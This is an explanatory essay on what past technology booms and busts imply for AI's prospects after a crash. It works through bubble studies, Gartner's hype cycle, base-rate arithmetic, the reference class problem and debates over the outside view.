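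Limits can also move. Batteries held back electric cars for most of a century, until lithium-ion batteries made them practical. No comparable discovery could make a cubic metre of helium lift much more, because even a vacuum would lift only about a sixth more. A limit set by the weight of air is therefore stronger evidence that a technology will not recover than a limit set by the best battery on sale.

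The third sign, missing investment, separates the cases best, since only the three technologies that transformed the economy get a clear "yes". A random choice of three of the nine cases would match those three one time in 84. This is weak evidence, though, because the signs come from comparing the same cases. Missing investment is also the sign that benefits most from hindsight. We can easily name what factory electricity needed in 1904 because we know what owners later bought. In 1937 airship supporters could also name what they needed, helium, and might have expected the United States to sell it.

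Self-driving cars are the most useful warning against treating one reading of these signs during a bust as final. In October 2022 they had only one clear "yes", which would have ranked them level with Web3 and below airships. Two years later, fast-growing paid rides would have changed the result, so an observer should check the signs again every year or two.

Nine cases are too few to weight the signs or derive a probability from them. Testing the signs properly would require scoring technologies during a bust, publishing the scores and waiting for the outcomes, as Brooks has done with his own dated forecasts since 2018.

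## Counting how often hyped technologies recover

Academics, journalists and banks have compiled longer lists of cases. The percentages quoted from these lists run from 20% to 75%, largely because they measure different things. A study may report the share of successful technologies that had a bubble, or the share of booms that ended in a bust. Someone judging AI in late 2026 wants to know the share of technologies that succeeded after a bust, which is much harder to measure.

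### What a crash is evidence of

A crash in share prices counts against a technology only if failed technologies crash more often than successful ones. Goldfarb and Kirsch use racehorses to show why the comparison matters. Suppose most winners of the Triple Crown, a set of three American races, ate more oats than vegetables. A breeder can't conclude that oats make horses fast, because the horses that came last may have eaten the same diet. Much of the research on bubbles had a similar problem, because it examined famous bubbles and left out technologies that never had one.

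Goldfarb and Kirsch started instead from the major innovations that economists had identified for research on long waves of economic growth. They studied 58 that appeared between 1850 and 1970. For each one they read newspapers and business histories to find out what investors had believed and whether share prices had soared and crashed. They then fixed their explanation and tested it on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery. They illustrate their four conditions for a bubble with cases like these:

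1. Nobody knows who will make the money. In the early 1920s it was unclear whether radio's profits would come from broadcasts, receivers or transmitters, and some department stores ran broadcasts just to attract shoppers. The telephone became less uncertain once the Supreme Court upheld Alexander Graham Bell's broad patent, which shut out his rivals.
2. Investors can buy shares in companies that depend on the technology alone. Someone excited about electric cars can buy shares in Tesla, whereas General Motors makes many other cars as well.
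3. Investors share a persuasive story. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 airline and aircraft businesses sold shares to the public. Polyester and the laser had no such event, and neither had a boom.
4. Many of the buyers are new to investing. During the dot-com boom, customers of the online broker E*Trade were more than seven times as likely to trade with borrowed money as customers of Merrill Lynch, an established firm.

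None of these conditions depends on whether people keep using the technology. In January 1926 a share in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading American radio company, cost $43. It reached $568 in September 1929 and fell to $15 in 1932. Even with dividends included, it did not return to its 1929 price until the 1960s, when RCA made most of its money from television. Yet the proportion of American households with a radio rose from about 40% in 1930 to more than 80% in 1940.

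The study's definitions are a weakness. Goldfarb and Kirsch call any steep rise and fall in prices a boom and bust, but call it a bubble only if many novices had invested and a clear story had circulated. These are two of the four conditions, so their bubbles were bound to meet both. The comparison with technologies such as polyester, which had no boom of any kind, is more informative.

Some cases are also hard to classify, such as the telephone, which a count of bubbles could reasonably include or leave out. Goldfarb and Kirsch found that in 1879 Bell's company was selling shares with a face value of $100 for $50. Within months Western Union, the main telegraph company, agreed to stay out of telephones, and the last shares in the issue sold for $600. Shares in the company's successor then rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, halved by the summer of 1884, and later recovered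 to between $200 and $230. Buyers may have been caught up in a frenzy or responded sensibly to news about competitors and patents. Twelve people owned more than half of the shares in 1879, which suggests that novices played little part at that stage.

### Brush lighting in Cleveland and London

Goldfarb and Kirsch's clearest evidence that a crash can depend on something other than the technology is the history of one invention in two cities. On 29 April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit Cleveland's main square with twelve arc lamps, which make light by sending a current across the gap between two carbon rods. Newspapers reported that the lamps turned night into day. Rich local businessmen who knew Brush or his associates financed the Brush Electric Company, with a capital of $3 million. They mostly meant to keep their shares and live off the profits.

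Cleveland had no bubble, despite the uncertainty and an exciting story. Outsiders found it hard to invest. The city had no stock exchange until 1900, and until then local newspapers quoted share prices for only two of the companies connected with Brush. Perhaps forty dubious promoters tried to raise money for lighting companies in the city, but there is little evidence they raised much.

The Anglo-American Brush company in London sold Brush's system in Britain through smaller companies called "little Brushes", each with its own territory. British electrical companies that registered in the first five months of 1882 had permission to raise £9 million. In mid-May, Anglo-American Brush's shares lost £600,000 in value in three days.

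The London Stock Exchange charged lower commissions than New York's and would list any share that it could find buyers for. It settled trades every two weeks, so a speculator could buy shares he could not afford and sell them before payment was due. New York settled trades the next day and kept small companies out. In 1914 the average company on the London exchange was still about a fifth as large as the average in New York.

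Electric lighting spread in both countries, so the London crash is better evidence about London's stock market than about electric lighting. The crash may still have done harm. Goldfarb and Kirsch argue that it helped the gas companies get a restrictive law through Parliament, and that London stayed dark well into the 1890s while Paris and New York were lit. But the gas companies had reason to lobby against electricity even without a crash. London also differed from Paris and New York in many ways besides its stock market, and Goldfarb and Kirsch warn against relying on one example.

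### How adoption can bring prices down

Share prices can also fall because a technology is succeeding. The model of railway shares by Pástor and Veronesi, which Odlyzko disputed, shows how. Pastor and Veronesi (2006), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, assume that nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be, and that investors learn as companies use it. The price then moves in steps:

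1. A few small companies try the technology. If it fails, their owners lose money but the rest of the economy barely notices. Investors can protect themselves by holding many other shares, so they don't demand a high return for the risk.
2. Early results are good. Investors expect higher profits, and the possibility that the technology will turn out to be extremely productive raises prices further.
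3. The technology looks likely to spread through the whole economy. Its failure would now hurt almost every company, so holding other shares no longer gives much protection.
4. Investors demand a higher return for bearing this wider risk. The price of a share has to fall for its future profits to represent a higher return, and the fall can outweigh the good news about profits.

Suppose investors expect a share to pay a £1 dividend next year and the dividend to grow by 4% a year after that. If they want a 7% return, the share is worth 1/(0.07 − 0.04), or about £33. Then the technology spreads, and expected growth rises to 5%, but investors now want a 9% return. The share is now worth 1/(0.09 − 0.05), or £25, which is a quarter less even though its prospects have improved.

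In the model, investors cannot predict this fall because they don't know beforehand that the technology will spread. A historian looking back at a successful technology therefore sees a bubble, but investors could not have profited by spotting it. The effect is strongest when a technology is very uncertain and spreads quickly.

If this were the usual cause of crashes, a crash would be a mildly good sign. Pastor and Veronesi found support for the model in American data on railways from 1830 to 1861 and on the internet from 1992 to 2005. But people adopted both technologies, so the data cannot show how shares behave when a technology fails. The model also doesn't explain much of the ordinary disappointment in these busts. British railways earned less per mile in 1848 than in 1845, and eToys ran out of money. Rising risk may have made those crashes worse, but investors had also expected too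 much.

Tight credit can also cause busts. Deutsche Bank's research institute has compared the shares of companies linked to 19 technologies over two centuries, and Teleborsa's *Dalle ferrovie all'AI* (2026) reports that nearly all the severe busts needed an extra trigger, such as a recession or a credit squeeze. A company whose product sells well may still fail if its bank stops lending.

Investors who stay through a crash may still do well in the end. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn't equate with bubbles* summarises a yearbook from the Swiss bank UBS on returns from 1900 to 2025. American technology shares returned 14.1% a year over the last 29 years of that period, against 10.0% for the whole American market. At those rates $1 grows to about $46 in technology and $16 in the market, even though the period includes the dot-com crash. Railway shares have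 also beaten the American market since 1900. The starting dates favour both investors, because the technology investor bought about three years before the 2000 peak and the railway investor bought after the bankruptcies of the 1870s and 1890s.

### The hype cycle as a model

Many people in the technology industry expect a recovery after a crash because of a diagram. Gartner, an American research firm, publishes charts that place new technologies along a curve called the hype cycle. The height of the curve represents people's expectations, and a technology moves along it through five stages:

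1. The innovation trigger, when a breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking.
2. The peak of inflated expectations, when more people use the product but enthusiasm still runs ahead of proof.
3. The trough of disillusionment, when early users fail to get what they hoped for and interest wanes.
4. The slope of enlightenment, when companies work out what the technology is good for.
5. The plateau of productivity, when it comes into ordinary use.

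The curve is close to a graph of Amara's law, and it has the same defect. It shows every technology eventually reaching the plateau, although Gartner does drop technologies from its charts and marks some as likely to become obsolete first.

Technologies can also move backwards on Gartner's hype cycle. Campus Technology's *Cloud AI Services Slide Back to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reports that Gartner had moved cloud AI services, which let companies rent AI tools over the internet, from the slope of enlightenment back to the trough. Since the cycle allows a technology to move in either direction, at any speed, it cannot support a forecast that AI will recover because it has reached the bottom.

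The Economist tested the hype cycle in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, extending Michael Mullany's 2016 work. It used Gartner's past charts to follow technologies over time and added its own calculations. Perhaps a fifth of the technologies went through every stage, from innovation to excitement, disappointment and wide use. It estimated that six in ten of those that entered the trough of disappointment never recovered. Solar power, social media and cloud computing spread without a comparable slump.

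The two estimates imply that about half of the technologies entered the trough, because the 20 in every 100 that entered it and recovered were 40% of all that entered. The other half spread without a slump, faded without one, or had not yet reached that stage. The hype cycle therefore poorly describes what usually happens, but a technology that has entered the trough still has a reasonable chance of recovering.

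These estimates depend on Gartner's judgement of where each technology belonged in each year. Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Economist that the data are "vibe-based" and hard to draw firm conclusions from. The charts also mix very different things. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) includes prompt engineering (the skill of wording requests to an AI system) alongside autonomous vehicles and AGI. It also drops "operational AI systems" because Gartner had absorbed that entry into a broader one, "AI engineering". A researcher who counts every dropped entry as a failure would include this one, though companies may be using the same systems under another name. The true rate of recovery could therefore be higher than four in ten.

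### Matching each count to a probability

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), by Alina Sorescu and colleagues, is the best-known academic count. They took 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and tested whether shares in the company behind each one rose rapidly and then fell. They found this pattern in 37 of the 51, or 73%. The bubbles were larger for innovations that were more radical, more visible to the public, and better able to gain value from other companies' products, as a games console does from games. Companies usually sold new shares during the bubble, and sold more when the bubble was bigger.

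Sorescu and colleagues included only major innovations, so a technology that a crash had killed early on would not have been on their list. People often use this study to reassure investors. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* cites the 37 bubbles and adds, correctly, that most did not stop the technologies from spreading around the world, but a list chosen this way could hardly have shown anything else.

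They also found that someone who owned a company's shares from the start of its bubble to the end did better than the market. This is of little use to investors, who cannot know when a bubble is starting. Most investors in the Railway Mania of the 1840s bought when prices were already high.

Deutsche Bank published its own study on 30 November 2026. It analysed thousands of companies, with the help of AI tools, and dated the stages of each technology. Eight of the 18 technologies counted, or 44%, had a "shakeout", meaning a steep fall in share prices together with companies leaving the industry. The bank counts a company as leaving if it is taken over, goes bankrupt, is nationalised or is broken up. It left AI out of the 18 as unfinished.

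The bank's 44% and Sorescu's 73% both estimate how often a successful technology has a bust. They differ partly because the bank's test is stricter. The falls that Teleborsa lists from the study show how much depends on the test:

| Technology | Fall in shares from their peak |
|---|---|
| Radio, after 1929 | 97% |
| Internet, after 2000 | 92% |
| Piston-engined aircraft | 90% |
| Mobile phones | 66% |
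| British railways, after 1845 | 51% |
| Smartphones | 23% |
| Personal computers | 12% |

Six of these seven technologies had a bust if that means a fall of at least 20%, but only four did if it means at least 60%. Even the size of a famous crash is uncertain. The bank puts the fall in British railway shares at 51%, while Campbell and Turner's index fell 66%. The two measures may cover different companies or treat calls for further capital differently.

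The bank also looked for conditions that came before share prices peaked. Мінфін's *Deutsche Bank назвав три сигнали піку ринку ШІ* (2026) gives the thresholds:

- Shares linked to the technology double within two years.
- They beat the wider market by at least 50 percentage points over the same two years.
- An index that gives large companies more weight beats one that weights all the technology's companies equally by 25% or more.
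- The number of listed companies in the industry doubles in three years.
- The price of shares compared with average profits over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation, stands more than 50% above its 20-year average.

Four or five of these conditions held before the crashes of 1929 and 2000, and three hold for AI. Мінфін, a Ukrainian financial site, lists the first three as the ones that hold for AI. Teleborsa and newmoney's *Deutsche Bank*, a Greek report that draws on the broadcaster CNBC, instead list the first two and high share prices relative to profits. In both accounts, the bank treats the conditions as signs of vulnerability, not of when a crash will come. The conditions also concern only investors' losses.

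William Gildea's study starts from a much broader list of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. Warren and Gildea report that about 200 of them had a boom that required heavy physical construction, and that 75% of those booms ended in a bust. In the busts, shares fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. Gildea did not limit the study to technologies that transformed the economy, and the busts include bicycles and American nuclear power. The 75% therefore counts busts whatever later became of the technology.

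| Count | Cases | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorescu and colleagues | 51 major innovations | Chance that a successful innovation had a bubble | 73% |
| Deutsche Bank | 18 transformative technologies | Chance that a transformative technology had a shakeout | 44% |
| Gildea | About 200 construction booms | Chance that a boom ended in a bust | About 75% |
| The Economist | Technologies on Gartner's charts | Chance that a technology goes through the whole cycle | About 20% |
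| The Economist | Technologies that entered the trough | Chance that a technology comes back | About 40% |

Only the last row gives the probability that matters after a bust, and it has the weakest data behind it.

### From a bubble to a probability of success

The chance that a successful technology had a bubble differs from the chance that a technology with a bubble will succeed. Similarly, very few tall people play professional basketball, even though almost every professional player is tall. Calculating one probability from the other requires two more figures, and nobody has measured either well.

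The first is the share of hyped technologies that become transformative. Assume that it is 10%. The second is the share of the remaining technologies that also had a bubble. Assume first that it is 90%. Finally, assume that Sorescu's 73% holds for transformative technologies, although her list of major innovations is wider than that. Now take 1,000 hyped technologies:

1. 100 become transformative, and 73 of those have a bubble.
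2. 900 do not, and 810 of those have a bubble.
3. In total 883 technologies have a bubble, and 73 of them are transformative, which is about 8%.

Learning that a technology had a bubble lowers its chance of becoming transformative from 10% to 8%. If only 50% of the other technologies had a bubble, then 450 of the 900 did, and the chance is 73 out of 523, or 14%. So even if the share of successful technologies that had a bubble stays the same, a bubble can be a slightly bad sign or a slightly good one, depending on how many of the others had one.

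| Assumed share of other technologies with a bubble | Others with a bubble, out of 900 | Chance that a technology with a bubble becomes transformative |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810 | 8% |
| 73% | 657 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 14% |
| 25% | 225 | 24% |

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the evidence appears when a claim is true than when it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the claim's probability unchanged. Here the ratio is 0.73 divided by the share of other technologies that had a bubble. It is about 0.8 if that share is 90% and about 1.5 if it is 50%. By comparison, a sign ten times as common among transformative technologies as among others would raise a 10% chance that a technology is transformative to 53%.

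Gildea's figure offers a rough check on the assumptions. If 75% of all booms end in a bust, then 750 of the 1,000 technologies had one. Of those, 73 are transformative and 677 are not, which means about 75% of the 900 non-transformative technologies had a bust. The chance that a technology is transformative after a bust is then 9.7%, close to the 10% for all 1,000, so on these figures a bust is almost worthless as evidence. The check is only rough because Gildea counted busts after construction booms, while Sorescu and colleagues counted bubbles in the shares of individual companies.

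The estimate depends more on the percentage of hyped technologies assumed to become transformative than on whether there was a bubble. If that percentage is 30%, a technology that has had a bubble has a 26% chance of becoming transformative if 90% of those that don't become transformative also had one, and a 38% chance if half of them did. Both figures are well above any in the first two examples. Two people who disagree about whether AI will transform the economy probably disagree about the starting percentage, and a crash in AI shares gives them little reason to agree more.

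The absence of a bubble would also be evidence about whether a technology is transformative. If 90% of the other technologies had a bubble, then 27 transformative technologies and 90 others had none, so a technology without a bubble has a 23% chance of being transformative. If only half of the others had one, the chance is about 6%.

These calculations support the argument that a crash does not show that AI is a dead end. They do not support treating a crash as a stage on the way to success. That would require evidence that failed technologies crash much less often than successful ones. The crashes of airships, home 3D printers and Web3 companies suggest otherwise, but these examples are too few to establish how often failed technologies crash.

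### What distorts the counts

Selection on success does not bias Sorescu's figure as an estimate of how often major innovations have bubbles, but it does make the figure a poor estimate of how often technologies with bubbles succeed. Deutsche Bank's list has a further problem. It includes AI among the 19 technologies it describes as transformative, so using the list as evidence that AI will be transformative is circular.

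The best remedy is a list made before the outcomes were known, such as Gartner's old charts. They include many technologies that people have since forgotten, which is why The Economist's count found so many failures. The charts are still incomplete, because Gartner chose technologies that its customers were already talking about.

Unfinished cases bias the count in the opposite direction, because some technologies that have not yet recovered still will. Suppose 100 technologies have entered a trough, half of them long ago and half recently, and 60% of each group will eventually recover. By now, 30 of the older technologies have recovered, but only 10 of the recent ones have. Someone counting today would find 40 recoveries and conclude that 60% of the technologies never recover, when the true figure is 40%.

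Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They include each of those patients only for the years they were observed, without counting them as cured or dead. A count of technologies could do the same and report the share that had recovered five, ten and twenty years after entering a trough.

Even the start of a bust can be unclear. The Economist's article appeared in 2024, after shares in the main Western AI companies had fallen 10% in a month. By Deutsche Bank's measure, AI shares then beat the market by 28% in the third year after ChatGPT's launch, before falling 19.3% behind it in the fourth. Anyone who had recorded the summer of 2024 as the start of AI's bust would have had to correct the entry within months.

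The counts also don't separate transformative technologies from those that are merely widely used. The Economist's 40% is the share of technologies that came back into use, and some of those did little to change the economy. If one in five of them became transformative, a technology entering the trough would have an 8% chance of becoming transformative, and if half did, the chance would be 20%. Nobody has measured what share of them did, either. Lists of major innovations have a similar problem, since Goldfarb and Kirsch's sample includes polyester alongside electric lighting.

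The cases are not all independent. Radio and aviation shares both crashed after 1929, and internet and mobile phone shares both crashed after 2000, so these four busts came from only two market crashes. This overlap makes the percentages less certain than they would be with the same number of independent cases, and it is one reason to try several reference classes before trusting any of them.

None of the counts is much help with AI's own past, because they measure share prices or Gartner's opinion, and AI's winters were mainly funding cuts. No company's shares depended on AI in the early 1970s, so a bubble was impossible by Goldfarb and Kirsch's second condition, and a study of share prices would find no bust. A few expert-system companies sold shares to the public in the 1980s, but the winter that followed mostly affected laboratories and company budgets. Gartner's charts track expectations,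 which are a closer measure of a winter than share prices, but the firm published the first chart in 1995, several years after the second winter began.

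## Choosing the comparison cases

Counts of past booms and busts disagree partly because each covers a different group of cases. AI belongs to all of these groups, since it appears on Gartner's charts, has set off booms in shares and construction, and was one of the computing fields oversold in the 1960s. The customer waiting for a kitchen had the same problem, since her job had a 70% chance of running late in one class of jobs and a 20% chance in another.

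### One case in many classes

Choosing comparison cases raises what philosophers call the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, described it in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). Any single event belongs to many classes, the outcome occurs at a different rate in each, and the statistics don't show which rate applies to the event. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For example, a doctor estimating a 50-year-old smoker's chance of living to 80 should use figures for smokers of that age, not for everybody.

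This advice doesn't help when a case belongs to two classes and nobody has figures for the overlap. Suppose 40 of the 100 technologies in one class recovered, 10 of the 100 in another did, and 10 technologies belong to both. All or none of the 10 in both classes could have recovered, so their recovery rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues that the problem arises whether probability is defined as a frequency, as a person's degree of belief, or in any of the other main ways. Someone who believes AI has a 30% chance of recovering from a crash still has to decide which past cases should shape that belief. Hájek thinks the definitions that avoid the problem do so by giving no guidance on what to believe. He proposes treating every probability as conditional. A technology then has one chance of recovery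 given that its shares crashed and another given that its customers left, but no single true chance. He concedes that anyone who has to act must still choose which condition to use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that the hard part is working out which facts ought to constrain a belief.

According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a reference class for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single prediction. An insurer can check its driver classes against the claims that come in and redraw the ones that predict poorly. The AI boom is a single case, so forecasters can't test their choice of reference class this way.

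### The case for the outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky worried more about people ignoring comparison cases than about people choosing the wrong ones. A publisher judging a new novel, for example, knows its plot and author, and also how similar novels usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky found that people rely mainly on what they know about the particular case, even when they know little. Planners therefore underestimate how long their projects will take. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds, and each mishap looks too unlikely to plan for. But if there are ten possible independent mishaps, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

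Their remedy was to ask how long such projects usually take. Later writers call this the *outside view*, and call reasoning from the details of the case the *inside view*. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they needed 18 to 30 months. Then one of them asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams, and he recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. They carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result. This is only one story, and the comparison cases came from one man's memory, but they gave a much better forecast than the team's own estimates.

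Forecasters can take the outside view and still use what they know about the particular case. Kahneman and Tversky suggested making an intuitive estimate and then moving it towards the class average, by an amount that depends on how accurate such estimates usually are. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type sell 4,000 on average. If she can pick the better seller from two manuscripts 80% of the time, her accuracy score is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect judgement. Her corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800. An editor who did no better than chance should forecast 4,000 for every book of that type. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had tested the procedure systematically, but the principle still applies to AI. Researchers have a poor record of forecasting human-level machines, so their confidence should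 move an estimate only slightly from the base rate.

Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, turned the idea into a three-step method. The forecaster finds a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The British government adopted the method for transport projects in 2004. In a class of 172 finished roads, 80% had cost no more than 32% over budget. A road estimated at £100 million therefore needed a budget of £132 million to keep the chance of an overrun to one in five.

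Edinburgh's second tram line was the first project to go through this check. Its promoter added 25% for surprises to a base cost of £255 million, bringing the total to about £320 million. Consultants who applied the figure for railways got £400 million. Edinburgh spent £776 million on a single line that opened in 2014 and was shorter than the planned network. That project differs too much from the one the promoter costed for a direct comparison, but its final cost was closer to the consultants' estimate than to the promoter's. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) says that anyone who departs from the class's figure must have very robust, reliable and clear evidence that the risks are different.

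The method also protects against dishonest forecasts, because it does not use the promoter's reasoning. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that railways go over budget by about twice as much as roads. Railway promoters usually compete for national money, while road money tends to arrive in blocks without competition. A study of traffic forecasts found that deliberate slanting was a main cause of error in 25% of the rail projects and in none of the road projects. AI companies raising money from investors are in much the same position as the railway promoters.

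These successes come from fields with many similar cases. Flyvbjerg acknowledged that a reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may fail to predict outcomes beyond all precedent. He thought most projects avoid this problem, since even a city's first tram, for example, uses technology that other cities know well. AI has no comparable earlier cases to draw on.

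### Objections to the outside view

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, complained that people on the discussion site Less Wrong were citing a class of past cases in order to declare further argument unnecessary. One commenter had argued that belief in a "Singularity", a sudden leap in machine intelligence, belongs with all past beliefs in the coming of a new world, and that none of those came true.

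Yudkowsky accepted that forecasting from similar past cases works for homework. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, and when researchers asked when they usually finished, they answered correctly. In another experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week early, while people who made no such plans expected to finish four days early. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas. In these examples, a forecaster has many past cases, the new case is as similar to them as they are to each other, and the same causes are probably at work in all of them. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from the same barrel. He saw no comparable set of cases for self-improving AI, and thought people could find one to support whatever they already believed,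 leading to an exchange he called "reference class tennis".

The economist Robin Hanson, whose own forecast was among those criticized, replied on the same page that he had spent years arguing the details and had never tried to stop the conversation. He saw inside and outside views as the ends of a scale. Outside views use simple, visible features of a case, while inside views use longer chains of reasoning about its workings, so the question is how well grounded each description is. Another commenter added that a person can expect an argument to be weak, and say so, without refusing to hear it. That seems right, and Yudkowsky's complaint then applies to a habit of some people who use the method. Yudkowsky's point about the barrel is more important because it concerns whether the method's successes carry over to AI at all.

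Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, went further and proposed giving up the term. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists the things he had heard people call the outside view, including using reference classes, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The evidence for the outside view comes from classes with many close cases, and he thought people were relying on its reputation to justify the other uses. He wants people to name the method they are using, and to call a loose comparison with a few cases an analogy. One reviewer replied that people misuse plenty of useful words, and that remembering to take the outside view had often improved his own forecasts. Another kept the terms “inside view” and “outside view” to distinguish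 arguments based on mechanisms from arguments based on patterns.

Kokotajlo's advice is useful here whether or not people keep using the term. The Economist's count of technologies on Gartner's charts is a rough reference class. "Railways and the internet crashed too" is an analogy. Forecasting next year's traffic from five years of measurements, as Coffman and Odlyzko did, is trend extension. All three can be worth doing, but they can go wrong in different ways.

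### How each side finds a class that suits it

The table lists classes that people have used for AI, or could easily use.

| Class | Result | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts of human-level AI since the 1950s | None came true on time | People who expect little from AI |
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world | None came true, by the Less Wrong commenter's count | The same people |
| Technologies that entered Gartner's trough | About 40% came back | Nobody in particular |
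| Computing fields that overpromised in the 1960s | Most delivered in the end | People who expect AI to spread |
| Railways, electricity and the internet | All transformed the economy | The same people |
| Farming, industry and earlier jumps in growth (Hanson) | Growth became many times faster | People who expect drastic change |

In the fifth row, people chose the cases because of how they turned out. Hanson's class has a subtler version of this fault. He started with animal brains, early humans, farming and industry, and reasoned that another such jump might make the economy double every week or two. But his list includes only jumps that happened, and omits developments that looked like jumps and then fizzled. The class is also tiny, with only three ratios between successive growth rates. The number of human hunters doubled about 150 times faster than animal brains had grown, the number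 of farmers doubled about 270 times faster than hunters, and the economy now doubles about 57 times faster than farming populations did. Applying each ratio to today's doubling time of 15 years gives answers from about three weeks to about three months, so even if the class is sound, it doesn't give a single figure.

The class of beliefs that a new world is coming has the opposite fault. In 1940, someone who expected a single bomb to destroy a city would have sounded like a prophet of doom, but nobody now counts that belief among the failed prophecies. If people remove beliefs from the class once they come true, its success rate will always be zero.

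### A procedure for choosing

No procedure can find the one right class, but a good one makes it harder to choose a class for its answer. It has six steps:

1. Fix the outcome and the date. "AI recovers" is too vague to count. "More than half of companies use it for regular work 20 years after the bust" can be checked against surveys.
2. Write the entry rule before looking at results. One rule might admit every technology whose leading companies lost at least half their share value between 1850 and 2005. The closing date gives every case 20 years to recover.
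3. Admit failures and successes by the same rule. This means searching old share lists and newspapers, where airships and railways both appear, instead of histories of great inventions.
4. Use several classes. They should differ in something that matters, such as whether the bust hit shares, research budgets or customers.
5. Give each class a weight and state the reason for it.
6. Change the weights and report how far the answer moves.

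Suppose that 40% of technologies recovered after a share-price crash, and 10% recovered after customers had tried them and left. These rates are invented for illustration. AI has features of both groups, and a forecaster who weights them equally would estimate a 25% chance of recovery (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%).

| Weight on the 40% class | Weight on the 10% class | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 16% |
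| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 34% |

The forecaster should report 25% together with the range from 16 to 34%. Whether that range is too wide depends on the decision. An investor who would sell only if the chance of recovery were below 10% can keep her shares at any of these weights. One who would sell below 25% needs to think harder about the weights, and more precise estimates of either rate won't help him.

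The 40% recovery rate is uncertain too. If it came from 8 recoveries among 20 cases, chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. With equal weights, the estimate could then be anywhere from 16% to 36%, a range about as wide as the one from changing the weights. The weighted average also doesn't measure how often technologies with both kinds of bust recover. That rate could be higher or lower than both of the rates being averaged.

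Forecasters can adjust the base rate using evidence about AI itself, such as whether paid use is growing. If growing use is twice as common among technologies that recover as among those that don't, this evidence raises a base rate of 25% to an estimate of 40%. But if the comparison class includes only technologies with growing use, the base rate already reflects that evidence, and counting it again would wrongly raise the estimate from 40% to 57%.

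### Whether "AI" is one technology

Any rule for choosing cases has to define what counts as one case. AI's record looks worse if each AI winter counts as another failure of the same technology, and better if rule-based programs, expert systems and today's trained neural networks count as three technologies that share a name.

There are good reasons to count them as one technology. The same laboratories and sponsors were often involved, and researchers kept making the same mistake of assuming that a program that handled a small demonstration would also handle the real problem. Counting them separately would also let anyone selling the latest version of a disappointing product call it a new technology with no past failures.

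On the other side, the methods work differently and failed for different reasons. In an expert system people write the rules, and DEC's maintenance bill grew because its staff had to keep rewriting them. Nobody writes the rules for a neural network, which adjusts millions of numbers until its answers fit the examples. The shared name is also partly an accident. John McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" for the Dartmouth workshop partly to keep it apart from cybernetics, a rival field. Programs that succeed tend to lose the name. Few people still think of route planners or cheque readers as AI, although AI researchers worked on both problems. If only the failures are still counted as AI, the field's record will look worse than it is.

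Even if neural networks are counted separately, defenders of today's networks still have two earlier disappointments to explain. The Perceptron of 1958 was a neural network, and enthusiasm for it faded after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on its limits in 1969. Networks came back in the 1980s with a better training method, then lost ground to other techniques in the 1990s.

Whether to look at the whole field of AI or a single method depends on the question. The whole field is the better choice for judging how far to trust AI researchers' forecasts, because the forecasters and their incentives carried over from one method to the next. The method matters more for predicting whether businesses will keep using a product, since it determines what the product costs and what it can do.

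### Repeated failures that ended

A technology can fail repeatedly and then succeed because something it depends on has improved. Electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century. Congress funded research into them in 1976, but this did not bring them back. General Motors tried again in 1996 with the EV1. Its first version carried about half a tonne of lead-acid batteries, which stored roughly 17 kilowatt-hours and gave it a range of about 100 km. Half a tonne of modern lithium-ion batteries stores more than four times as much, and their price fell by roughly 90% between 2010 and 2024. The earlier failures were good evidence about cars with lead-acid batteries but not about cars with lithium-ion ones.

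Powered flight looked just as hopeless. William Henson's Aerial Transit Company advertised a steam-powered airliner in 1843 and never built it. The French war ministry gave up on Clément Ader's steam aeroplane after trials in 1897. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, spent $50,000 of the US War Department's money on a machine that fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again on 8 December. After the first crash, *The New York Times* guessed that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew on 17 December.

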